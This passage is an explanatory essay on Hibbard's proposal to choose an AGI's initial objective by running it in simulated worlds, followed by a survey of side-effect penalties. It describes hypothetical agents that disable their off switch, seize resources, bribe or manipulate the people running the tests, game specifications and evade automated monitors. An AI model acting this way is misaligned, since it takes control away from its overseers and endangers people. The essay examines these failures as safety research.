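# Using Simulations to Choose a Low-Risk Initial Utility Function for an AGI

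## The proposal and the ideas behind it

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across most kinds of problem. Its designers have to choose its objective before anyone has seen it act in the world. With most earlier technologies, people could fix problems after they appeared. Bill Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the examples of drugs, cars and fossil fuels, which did unintended harm that people had time to notice, trace to its cause and respond to. An AGI with a bad objective may leave no such time. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, expects the first version of any AGI's objective to contain loopholes, because fallible people write it, and warns that people may not survive discovering some of them.

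Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had earlier built software for exploring weather simulations, suggested trying the objective out in a simulated world. Hibbard, in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, worked the idea out mathematically in 2012. In plain steps it goes like this:

1. The designers list candidate objectives, the ones they would consider giving the system.
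2. They run the proposed system in a simulated world under each candidate, many times over, because chance makes every run different.
3. Once the runs have finished, they look through the resulting futures and measure what has become of the people in them, such as their health and wealth.
4. They give the real system the candidate whose futures contain the least harm. This is its initial objective, the one it has when they first switch it on in the real world.

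Hibbard specified what he called a decision support system for the second and third steps and left the choice to the designers. The simulations show the future that the agent predicts will best fulfil its objective. Hibbard did not promise accurate forecasts, but a designer who dislikes the predicted future learns something about the objective even if the prediction is wrong.

### How an objective becomes behaviour

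A household robot whose owner wants coffee is an example of an agent. At each step it takes an action, such as rolling forward, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. It also has a world model, which is a program, usually learned from data, that predicts what the robot will observe after each possible action. The robot sees only part of the house, so these predictions are probabilities.

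A reward function scores each single step. Suppose it gives 1 for the step on which the coffee arrives and 0 for every other step. The utility function scores the whole course of events by adding up the rewards, with later rewards counting for less, which is called discounting. In symbols the utility is $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, coffee two steps away is worth 0.9² = 0.81, and coffee four steps away is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. (Hibbard uses the word "utility" for the score at each step and "value" for the discounted total. The arithmetic is the same.)

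The robot now has two routes. The short one takes two steps and goes through the hall where the cat sleeps, and the world model assigns a 30% chance to running over the cat on the first step. The long one takes four steps and avoids the hall. The robot calculates the expected utility of each route, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and takes the route with the higher value. The table compares two candidate objectives, one that rewards only coffee and one that also gives −1 for hitting the cat.

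| Candidate objective | Short route | Long route | Robot takes | Cat run over in 100 simulated trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee only | 0.81 | 0.66 | Short | About 30 |
| Coffee, and −1 for hitting the cat | 0.81 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.66 | Long | 0 |

In this small example of Hibbard's proposal, the simulation shows which objective is worse without harm to a real cat. The example also shows how much the result depends on the world model. If the chance of an accident in the model had been 10%, the short route would have been worth 0.72 under the second objective, and the robot would have driven through the hall under both objectives.

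Hibbard relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 to justify using a single number to represent everything that designers might care about. If an agent can compare any two gambles over outcomes, and its preferences satisfy three further conditions, then some utility function reproduces all of those preferences. One of the conditions rules out circular preferences, such as those of a robot that ranks coffee above tea, tea above juice and juice above coffee, and so has no best drink to fetch. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies AI risk, Hibbard concluded that an analysis of utility-maximising agents covers every agent able to decide among outcomes.

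The theorem guarantees that a suitable utility function exists but doesn't help to find it. Hibbard illustrates the difficulty with a company called Omniscience, whose AI talks to billions of people and has learned a model of society too complex for any human to understand. The chief executive tells the AI to maximise profits, sees the danger, and changes the instruction to maximise profits without harming anyone. The AI asks whether driving a hard bargain counts as harm, and points out that if it is too generous the company will fail, which will harm the shareholders. The executive would have to understand the AI's model of society to settle such trade-offs.

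### Unintended instrumental actions

The cat was harmed because the objective left it out. Other harms come from actions that would help with almost any objective. In the standard example, from *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines a highly intelligent AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The decimals never end, so more computing hardware would always let the AI calculate more of them. Hardware takes matter and energy, which people also use. People might also switch the AI off, which would stop the calculation. The AI cooperates with people as long as cooperation lets it calculate the most decimals. Once it expects more decimals from a world without humans, Bostrom writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn."

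The same concern applies to goals other than calculating pi. Bostrom argues that agents with very different goals would find the same things useful: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, reasoning better, improving their technology and acquiring resources. Setting a modest goal does not obviously help. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32, and keep gathering resources for further checks, as long as no other action had higher expected utility.

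The coffee robot can run into the same problem even with the improved objective. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. The long route is then worth 0.8 × 0.66, or about 0.52. If the robot first spends one step disabling its off switch, the coffee is certain to arrive at the fifth step, which is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the robot disables the switch. A designer might not foresee this from reading the reward function, which mentions only coffee and a cat.

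Stephen Omohundro, who described the pattern before Bostrom, called these tendencies "basic AI drives", and Bostrom calls them instrumental goals. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, prefers "unintended instrumental actions", arguing that the utility function already contains the agent's entire motivation, so there is no separate urge to seize resources that could conflict with it. On this view, whether an agent takes a harmful action depends on whether the action raises its particular utility function. If utility rises with human health and well-being, then the damage an action does to them itself lowers the agent's utility. Candidate utility functions can therefore differ in how much instrumental harm they lead to, and the proposal relies on being able to detect those differences by comparing them.

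This offers only limited reassurance, because the argument needs an objective that captures well-being accurately, and Hibbard accepts evidence from psychology that people cannot accurately write down their own values. He would have an AI learn them statistically from observing people, much as translation software learned languages from examples after rules written by linguists had done poorly. The pi machine also shows a weakness in the test. It behaves well as long as doing so serves its goal, so a simulation that stops early, or never gives the agent enough power to do without people, would not reveal the problem.

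### Testing beside proof

Hibbard turns to simulations because he doubts that anyone can prove an AI system safe in the real world, even if the agent is a mathematical object. He discusses the view of Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox that building AI above the human level without a provably safe design risks disaster. The laws of physics are unsettled, and an agent sees only part of its surroundings, has limited computing power, and must start from some assumption about which worlds are likely. Anything it proves about the world is therefore a statement about probabilities that depend on that assumption.

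In his own book, for example, Hibbard proves that a certain kind of agent will not choose to modify itself, and so will keep to its designers' intention. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility exactly and that the world can affect it only through its observations. A physical machine can only approximate this maximisation, and somebody can tamper with it directly. Faster theorem-proving would not solve this problem, because it comes from the proof's assumptions. Hibbard also concedes that his full design combines eight components and probably contains errors. Instead of relying on proof, he proposes using tests to estimate the probability of failure and make it as small as possible. He told MIRI that AI built on logical deduction might be easier to prove safe, but that he knew of no compelling demonstration of such a system.

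He would still test even with a proof, and he cites the practice of chip makers, who have used mathematical proof for years. The paper he cites, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes a project in which Intel engineers largely replaced testing with proof for one major component. The component carries out more than 2,700 distinct low-level instructions, and the work took about twenty person-years. Fewer bugs from this component reached the manufactured chip than from any other. The engineers also had a good reason to distrust testing alone, because a single instruction of one common type has 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations of inputs.

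Still, the proofs missed five bugs. Tests of the whole chip design caught two, and three got into the first manufactured chips. Two of the five were missed because the engineers had not finished the relevant proofs, and the other three because the specification was wrong. In one of those three, the component correctly followed its agreed protocol for dealing with the memory system, but the protocol gave the wrong result.

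A proof can show that a design meets its specification, but an AGI's objective is a large part of that specification and may itself be wrong. A proof that the coffee robot maximises expected utility would still hold while the robot drove over the cat. Running the agent and observing its behaviour can reveal that the objective was wrong. The Intel case supports Hibbard on this point, though it supports the use of proof about as strongly.

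In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) take the engineering principles for computer systems that pose significant risks and apply them to systems that use machine learning. They hold that testing alone is insufficient. One reason to agree is the number of possible inputs to the chip instruction, and the world has many more inputs than a chip.

### Written-in objectives and goals acquired in training

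Everything above assumes an agent with a utility function that somebody wrote down. The coffee robot uses its function every time it picks a route, so its behaviour changes if its owner edits the function. Developers build today's language models differently. They train a network to predict text, then further adjust its internal numbers to make outputs that score well more likely. This reward acts on the model during training, but the finished model contains no line of code that states an objective. Any goals it has are ones it acquired during training, and they may resemble what the developers were rewarding or something that merely tended to accompany reward.

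Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that some utility function describes a trained model's choices if they are consistent enough, but the developers did not write that function and cannot look it up.

Developers do write specifications. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses the document in training. Anthropic says that the text directly shapes how Claude behaves, but that Claude may not always live up to it.

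The reward also affects how a model behaves. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models exploit the letter of a task, for instance by getting a high score on a data-entry job without knowing what the job is. Every model tested did this in a wide range of settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards. The rate of exploitation rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% in one and 56% to 170% in the others. Probably none of the developers wanted this.

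*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied what happens when specification and reward conflict, by training models on written constitutions and then rewarding them for breaking the rules. The models learned the rewarded misbehaviour but otherwise lost only part of their earlier character. Models that had learned to answer harmful requests tended to argue that their rules did not apply, and did so more than a comparison model without the character training. After training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models with character training had fewer of their cheats caught by automated monitors than the comparison model did. That result comes from one model and two coding settings, so it may not generalise, but it suggests that a developer could read both the constitution and the reward function closely and still not know what the trained model would do.

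For a language model, then, the "initial objective" has to mean the whole combination of reward, specification and training that shapes the model, and a candidate objective is one such combination. Testing a candidate requires training a model with it first and then putting that model into the simulated world, because the model's goals may differ from those its developers intended. This is unlike testing a written utility function, where one can calculate, at least in principle, what an ideal maximiser would do.

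Whichever kind of system is tested, the proposal's value depends on whether simulation can identify an objective with no probability of serious harm, and on how well an agent's behaviour in a simulated world predicts its behaviour in the real one.

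## Hibbard's design for testing an agent in a simulated world

A decision support system needs a simulated world to run tests, and nobody could write a program that simulates human society by hand. Hibbard therefore has a first agent, π₆, learn the world by watching it. π₆ records a history of alternating actions and observations, then searches for the computer program that best explains that history. This program serves as the simulated world, and the agent whose objective is being tested acts inside it.

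### Learning a world from its history

Let $h$ be the history and $q$ a program that might have produced it. $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ outputs exactly the observations in $h$ when it receives the actions in $h$. The prior, $\rho(q)$, is the probability that π₆ gives to $q$ before seeing any evidence, and it shrinks as the program gets longer. π₆ picks the program for which the product of these numbers is largest:

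$$\lambda(h) = \operatorname{argmax}_{q} \; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad \rho(q) = 4^{-|q|}$$

Here $|q|$ is the length of the program $q$ in bits. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, implies that $\lambda(h)$ is the most probable program given the history $h$.

Hibbard gives a small example with two possible actions, a and b, in which every observation is either 0 or 1. The history is a, 1, a, 0, b, 1. One candidate program ignores the actions and outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The probability that it produces this history is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

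A rival program could store the list 1, 0, 1 and output it, which fits the history with probability 1 but captures no general rule. The prior penalises such programs because every extra bit of length divides a program's score by four. If the list program is two bits longer than the 80/20 program, its relative score is 1/16, or 0.0625, which is lower than the 80/20 program's 0.128. If it is only one bit longer, it scores 0.25 and beats the 80/20 program. More data favours the 80/20 program if its probabilities are correct, because its score then falls by a factor of about 1.65 per observation on average, while the score of a list that needs one more bit for each observation falls by a factor of 4.

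Using 4 as the base keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so all the programs of length $n$ together get a prior of at most $2^n \times 4^{-n} = 2^{-n}$. In the later book Hibbard uses $2^{-|q|}$ instead. He can do this because he switched to a programming language in which no program begins a longer one, which also keeps the total from exceeding 1. This penalizes length less, so the list program would lose only if it were at least three bits longer. At three bits, the comparison would be 0.125 to 0.128.

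A program can also have internal states that never appear in its output. The book gives a second program with two such states, in which the action and the current state determine the probabilities of what comes next. It can produce the same history through two sequences of states, with probabilities 0.024 and 0.2, so $P(h \mid q)$ is their sum, 0.224. In a model of the real world, the internal states represent everything the agent is not observing, including most people. The designers later need these states to see what has happened to those people.

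Hibbard's Proposition 1 is that a computer can find $\lambda(h)$ in a finite number of steps. He started from Marcus Hutter's universal AI, which weighs every program for a machine with unlimited memory. No finite computation can carry that out, so the proposition is an advance on Hutter's theory. The proof, in the companion paper, again uses the list program, which recites the whole history. If that program takes $n$ bits, it scores $4^{-n}$, and any program longer than $n$ bits must score less, however well it fits the history. π₆ can therefore ignore all longer programs and check the rest one by one.

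The proposition does not limit how long this takes. If the list program is 100 bits long, enough to store about a dozen letters of text, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs to check, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 80 trillion years. Hibbard accepts that the procedure is impractical but values it as a framework that is at least computable.

Proposition 1 also does not show that the most probable program is the true one. In the book, Hibbard shows that after an unlucky start, a wrong program can remain the most probable however long the history grows. He also shows that the most probable program and the true one come to behave very similarly in the long run, but only if actions are random and the world eventually settles into a single set of states, whatever happened at the beginning. This result does not cover a world that could settle permanently into either of two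 conditions, one with people and one without, which is the kind of world for which someone would want the test.

### Who acts while the system learns

To learn how people respond to an AI, π₆ needs a history that includes an AI's actions, but letting an untested agent act is the danger that the test is meant to prevent. Hibbard therefore has many separate AI systems of about human level, which he calls surrogates, communicate with people through speech and visually. π₆ records their actions as the actions in its history. In the book, each surrogate deals with only one person and doesn't communicate with other surrogates. Hibbard argues that this would prevent any surrogate from building the model of society that made his imaginary company Omniscience dangerous.

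The surrogates would themselves be AGIs, so testing one AGI would require a large population of others that have not passed such a test. The argument about isolation addresses the danger to society as a whole, but not the harm a surrogate might do to the one person it talks to. The proposal makes more sense for testing an agent far above human level, because developers might by then have years of experience with weaker systems that could serve as surrogates.

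π₆ does end up with a model of society, and Proposition 2 is Hibbard's reason for thinking that this is safe. It states that π₆ will report $\lambda(h)$ accurately and will take no unintended instrumental actions. π₆ has no utility function of the usual kind, but one can treat the score $P(h \mid q)\rho(q)$ as if it were one, and the report as its only action. The score depends on the program and on a history that is already over, so no report can change it, and π₆ gains nothing by lying. Seizing more computers would not raise it either. π₆ also makes no predictions, so it cannot choose a report for the effect the report will have on its readers. Hibbard comments that this may seem obvious, but that unintended behaviour is subtle enough to make a proof worthwhile.

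"Accurately" means that the report matches the computation, so a faithful report of a wrong model would satisfy the proposition. The proposition also leaves out the surrogates, the agent under test and the people who receive the model. I expect a government or an advertiser would want that part most.

Anyone who has the model can predict how a whole society will respond, even if no agent is attached to the model. Hibbard concedes that the wider design is "extremely intrusive" and suggests letting people opt out of talking to a surrogate or of almost all observation.

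### Running the proposed agent

The system now builds a simulated counterpart for every action and observation, one for one, and translates the recorded history into these terms. Hibbard marks everything on the simulated side with a prime, so $h'$ is a simulated history and $u'$ is the objective under test. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest value, where value follows two rules:

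$$v'(h') = u'(h') + \gamma' \max_{a'} v'(h'a')$$

$$v'(h'a') = \sum_{o'} \rho'(o' \mid h'a')\, v'(h'a'o')$$

The first rule defines the value of a situation as its own score, $u'(h')$, plus the discounted value of the best action available from there. The second defines the value of an action as the average value of the observations that could follow, weighted by their probabilities in the learned model. Each rule uses the other, so the agent in effect looks ahead through every possible sequence of actions and observations.

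Hibbard also requires that $u'(h') = 0$ for every history $h'$ longer than *future*, the time at which the simulation ends. The agent therefore gets no utility from anything that happens after that time.

This condition changes how the agent behaves near the end of a run. Suppose an agent caring for a village has two options. It can hand out medicine, which scores 0.5 at each step, or spend one step building a clinic, which scores 0 at that step and 1 at every later step. The discount factor is 0.9, and the outcome of each action is certain.

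| Steps left | Value of medicine now | Value of building now | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Medicine |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | Medicine |
| 3 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.36 | 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 | Clinic |
| No end | 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6 | 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 | Clinic |

An agent whose future has no end always builds the clinic, but the simulated agent won't build one in its last two steps. A designer who looked only at those steps would misjudge the objective. Hibbard warns of this and recommends ending the simulation later than the period the designers care about. The margin needed depends on the discount factor. If every step is worth the same before discounting, the share of an endless future's value that lies more than $n$ steps away is $\gamma^n$. For that share to fall below 1%, the margin has to be 44 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 459 steps when it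 is 0.99. Hibbard wants a discount factor close to 1 for the agent that finally acts in the world, so that long-term consequences count, and this would require a long margin.

Hibbard's book drops the condition. It lets the tested agent be any rule that turns histories into actions, including systems based on logical proof, which may have no utility function to set to zero. It requires only that the agent's goals concern the simulated world, that the run stops at *future*, and that nobody looks at the run before then. An agent that planned as though its world would continue would then keep building the clinic until the run ended. But its objective would no longer give it a reason to be indifferent to what happens after the run, and that indifference was one of the safeguards against bribery.

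### Looking at the finished futures

The agent takes an action, the model returns an observation, and the two keep alternating until the run ends. The system repeats the run many times to produce what weather forecasters call an ensemble, a set of possible futures from the same starting point.

A record of what the agent did and saw would leave out most of the world, so the system also reconstructs the model's internal states. In the two-state program above, two sequences of internal states could have produced the history, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.024. The system would draw the first with probability 0.2/0.224, or about 89%, and the second with probability of about 11%. In a model of human society, the same step reconstructs the lives of people the agent never met.

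Hibbard proposes combining the display from Vis5D, weather software he helped create, with something like Google Earth. Vis5D lets scientists move around inside a simulated weather system and run it through time. In the combined display, users could zoom in on any part of the inhabited world at any moment between the present and the end of the run. Icons would represent people and objects, with colours and shapes showing their condition. A grid of views, all showing the same place and time, would let users compare the runs of an ensemble side by side.

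Alongside the pictures, the system calculates statistics from each run. Hibbard suggests measuring human wealth, health and intelligence, but gives no formulas. To calculate these statistics, the system must recognise people in the output of a program that no human wrote, by matching that output against descriptions, images or recordings supplied in advance. Hibbard had already proposed this method for utility functions in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where he pointed out that the description may match nothing in the model that the agent learns. A health statistic could also be wrong in a way that is harder to notice, by counting only those people who still resemble the description.

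### What a run shows if it is not a forecast

Hibbard's simulations are meant to show which futures an objective favours among those the agent's model of the world allows. He insists that they do not have to predict events accurately, as a weather forecast must.

Suppose simulations of Bostrom's pi machine end with farmland covered in computing hardware by 2040. Even if the date or the kind of hardware is wrong, the designers have learned that this outcome scores higher under the objective than the alternatives the agent considered, including those in which the farms survive. They can reject the objective for that reason alone.

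A run in which the agent behaves safely is weaker evidence. The coffee robot with the improved objective avoided the cat when the chance of an accident was 30%, but not when it was 10%. A designer who saw only the 30% simulation would conclude that the objective protects the cat, but it does so only when the risk is high enough.

A single bad run can also mislead. If the chance of an accident is 10%, the robot hits the cat in about ten runs out of a hundred, even though hitting the cat lowers its utility. The robot is taking a risk, whereas the pi machine covers the farmland on purpose. One run may not be enough to distinguish a risk from an intended outcome, which is a good reason to look at the whole ensemble.

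Forecasts are harder to do without when designers use the simulation to estimate quantities such as the average health of the simulated population or the share of runs that end in disaster. These figures depend directly on the probabilities in the model. To say that an objective carries a 1% risk, the designers have to believe those probabilities, and the runs provide no independent check on them because the agent plans with the same model that generates its test world. Hibbard's claim that the test doesn't need forecasts therefore holds for rejecting bad objectives, but not for estimating the risk of a good one.

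### Bribes and manipulation

The learned model describes the real world, which includes the decision support system. An agent under test could therefore work out that people have built such a system and that the agent itself is running inside it. Hibbard considers what the agent might do with this knowledge.

If the agent's objective concerned the real world, the agent could try to use its simulated actions to manipulate the people who would later watch them. To prevent this, Hibbard defines $u'$ over the simulated world alone. An objective that rewards human health would then count only the health of simulated people.

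The agent could still attempt bribery by leaving a message in its simulated world, offering to work for the reader in the real one if the reader tampers with the simulation to raise the agent's score. Hibbard blocks this by having the score stop at the end of the run and by forbidding anyone to look at the simulation until then. By the time a user reads the offer, the simulation is over and the agent cannot gain anything.

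The ban on looking has to last until every simulation in the ensemble has finished. Hibbard notes that simulations running at the same time could affect one another through their users, so a tester who looks at the first finished run could let it influence those still running.

An agent might also rewrite its utility function so that later events counted after all. Hibbard relies on his earlier proof that, "under some usual assumptions", agents will not choose to do this. The proof treats the rewriting as an action that the agent evaluates with its current utility function. In the companion paper, Hibbard recommends that the agent that finally acts in the world relearn human values from time to time as part of its design, and he says that the proof does not apply to such an agent. The safeguard therefore does not cover the design he would most want to test.

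In the 2012 paper, Hibbard writes of these issues, "I do not claim they are completely resolved." The book omits that sentence and puts more weight on what the agent knows. Hibbard argues there that an agent clever enough to discover that it is in a simulation should also discover when the simulation ends and that nobody will look before then. He also concludes that the agent would not feign good behaviour to win its release, because its goals lie inside the simulation. These arguments assume that the designers can write the agent's objective, which the developers of a language model cannot do.

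### Comparison with an oracle AI

Hibbard relates his system to the "oracle AI" that Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). An oracle AI acts in the world only by answering questions, and they found that even this narrow role presents considerable challenges. Both designs restrict an AI to giving people information, but the oracle has to converse with its users and could use each answer to influence the next question. In Hibbard's system, the tested agent never talks to real people. Users see recordings of what it did and cannot question it.

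Hibbard also discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's conclusion that information will inevitably flow both ways between a simulation and the real world. Hibbard's design is consistent with this. A lot of information goes in, because π₆ builds the simulated world from observations of real people, and the purpose of the simulation is to get information out. Hibbard controls when it flows, with all of it going in before the run and coming out after. A recording of the run can still persuade the people who watch it, so the protection depends on the argument that the agent has no motive to persuade them.

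### The people who run the test

The equations cannot ensure that the users have the right motives, and Hibbard thinks the greatest risk comes from the users because they may be tempted to modify the system so that the agent acts in the real world on their behalf. The one-for-one matching of simulated and real actions would make this easier, because the table that translates the real world into the simulation also works in reverse. In the book, Hibbard adds that intelligent testers will see what the agent could do for them even if no one offers them a bribe.

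Hibbard cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, quoting a study of their safety according to which the human factor is perhaps the weakest link, and hopes that society can learn from managing them. He suggests that testers talk openly about the temptation as part of their working culture, and that test results be public so that people outside the project can judge them. In the interview with MIRI, he said he had thought since 2001 that the largest risks from AI were political rather than technical, and that some form of regulation was inevitable. Publishing the results has a drawback, because they would include detailed simulations of real people's lives.

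### The cost of computing it

Neither the 2012 paper nor the book contains a version of the system that anyone could run. Learning the model takes impossibly long, as the 100-bit example shows, and so does planning. An agent with ten possible actions and ten possible observations has 100 combinations at each step, so there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences over twenty steps. The agent has to plan again after every observation, and the designers want many runs for each candidate objective. Hibbard ends the paper by saying it would be useful to find computationally feasible implementations.

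Three years later he told MIRI that the agents in his book were also defined purely mathematically, that any practical version would have to use approximations, and that the book's suggestions about computing techniques did not go very deep. Approximation would make the results less accurate and would also remove the basis for Proposition 2, which holds because π₆ searches exhaustively for the highest score and does nothing else. A practical system would replace that search with something faster, probably a trained network, and its developers would need a new argument that the network has no goals beyond reporting what it has learned.

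## What makes an objective low-risk, and whether any is risk-free

The designers use the simulated futures to decide which candidate objective is least dangerous, and the answer depends on how they measure risk. Suppose an AGI will run a city's water supply for a year, and its designers count more than 50 deaths as serious harm. The only deadly risk under objective A is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dam failure that kills 2,000 people. The only deadly risk under objective B is a 1 in 20 chance of contamination that kills 100.

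| Measure of risk | Objective A | Objective B | Safer objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of serious harm | 0.1% | 5% | A |
| Expected loss (average deaths) | 2 | 5 | A |
| Worst case (deaths) | 2,000 | 100 | B |

Small changes can reverse these rankings. If the dam failure killed 10,000 people, A's expected loss would be 10 and B would be safer on that measure, though the probabilities of serious harm would not change. If the designers set the threshold for serious harm at 500 deaths, B's probability of causing it would fall to zero.

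Expected loss uses the most information, but it needs a common scale for unlike harms such as deaths and lost freedoms, and that is the kind of trade-off that defeated the chief executive of Omniscience. The worst case is little help with a very capable agent, because some conceivable run under almost any objective ends in human extinction, and all the candidates then tie. The probability of serious harm needs only a threshold, so it is the easiest to state as a requirement. A low-risk objective is one for which

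$$P(\text{serious harm} \mid \text{objective, agent, world, period}) < \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a limit that the designers state in advance. A risk-free objective is one for which this probability is zero. The definition ignores how far a harm exceeds the threshold, so designers would want a separate and much lower limit for the gravest harms.

### Agent, world and period

The formula includes four things because an objective has no level of risk on its own. The coffee robot's improved objective protects the cat in only some worlds. Bostrom's goal of calculating pi is harmless in a pocket calculator, which cannot acquire more hardware. The period matters just as much, since an agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm on any one day has a 31% chance of causing it at some point in ten years.

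The size of the stakes can also change how an agent behaves. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium of several language models, which is the share of a gamble's average payoff that a chooser will give up for certainty. Between the lowest stakes and $10 million, the premium rose from about 5% to roughly 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. An experiment at a single scale would have missed the change in the larger models. Their growing caution is reassuring, but the researchers are uncertain what causes it, so nobody can count on the trend continuing at stakes beyond those tested.

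### Doing nothing, or doing only a little

A utility function that assigns every future the same number is not risk-free, although it may seem to give the agent no reason to act. Every action ties for best, so the agent's behaviour depends on how its program breaks ties.

A reward for staying idle is more definite, but it can give the agent a reason to disable its off switch. Suppose an agent scores 1 for every idle step, with a discount factor of 0.99, and at each step there is a 1% chance that somebody switches it off permanently. Idling is then worth about 50. If the agent first spends a step disabling its off switch, it scores 0 for that step but can then idle forever, which is worth 99. The designers can remove this incentive by giving a switched-off agent the same score as an idle one. The agent then does nothing, which is useless and not always safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021)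 point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a system driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing.

Capping the task is less drastic. An agent that scores 1 for a single cup of coffee, and nothing for further cups, has no direct use for endless resources. But like the agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, it can always make success a little more certain. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier result that any behaviour which makes maximal long-term reward nearly certain must include extensive control over threats to the agent, including threats from humans. If armed guards around the kitchen raise the chance of coffee from 99% to 99.9%, the agent has a reason to post them. Telling the agent to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success wouldn't rule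 out the guards, because the plan that includes them also qualifies and nothing in the objective favours a harmless one.

Designers could also limit how hard the agent searches for good plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that this safeguard isn't worth its drawbacks because it weakens all of the agent's planning, good and bad alike. It considers a short planning horizon more promising. If training ignores everything that happens after a set time, it does not reward elaborate schemes whose benefits come later. Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments that this, combined with feedback from an overseer, can stop language-model agents from cheating over several steps. However, a short horizon also hampers long-term work, so the village agent would never build the clinic if it looked only two steps ahead.

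### Penalties on side effects

No designer can list everything that an agent should leave alone. A side-effect penalty tries to cover the omissions by charging the agent for changing the world at all:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designers wrote. The baseline $b_t$ is a reference state, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The function $d$ measures the distance between $s_t$ and $b_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

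Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the distance by what the agent has made impossible:

$$d(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\text{reach}(b_t, s) - \text{reach}(s_t, s),\, 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $\text{reach}(x, s)$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. Their two examples are an agent that could save time by walking through a vase and an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose there are ten states, and breaking either the vase or the eggs puts four of them permanently out of reach. The distance is then 0.4 in both cases. If the saved time is worth 0.15 and the omelette is worth 1, an agent with $\lambda = 1$ walks around the vase and breaks the eggs, as it should. If $\lambda$ is below 0.375, it breaks the vase,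 and if $\lambda$ is above 2.5, it makes no omelette.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look instead at what the agent could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of extra reward functions, which can be random, and subtracts this from the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\lambda \, \frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

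$Q_i(s,a)$ is the maximum discounted reward of kind $i$ that the agent could expect to collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch can then achieve more of almost everything, so it is penalized for disabling it. In five small grid worlds, the full method avoided the side effect every time, while a version that penalized only losses disabled the switch. In one of these worlds, as few as five random reward functions were enough. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the method also scales to more complex environments.

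Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the baseline, the state against which the agent's impact is measured. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it may interfere with ordinary events. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, such an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person from eating it. If the agent compares the world with one in which it never acted, it may rescue a vase from the belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step prevents this, but as Lindner and colleagues explain, it also removes good reasons to undo things. A robot that has opened the front door on its way to the shops is penalized once for the vase that the wind will knock over, and gains nothing by closing the door.

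A penalty on the amount of change also ignores what kind of change it is. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that pays for each kilogram of waste, so it switches to a reaction that produces less waste, though most of that waste is toxic. In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually alters the weather, so a strong penalty stops the agent from acting, while a weak one may allow real harm. Designers usually start with a high penalty weight $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but the useful range can be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from inaction to unsafe behaviour. A simulation is the right place for this search, provided it responds to the agent as the real world would.

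### Staying close to what people do

If people have done a job for years without a disaster, an agent that behaves much as they do should be fairly safe. Jessica Taylor built this idea into a design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the design, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

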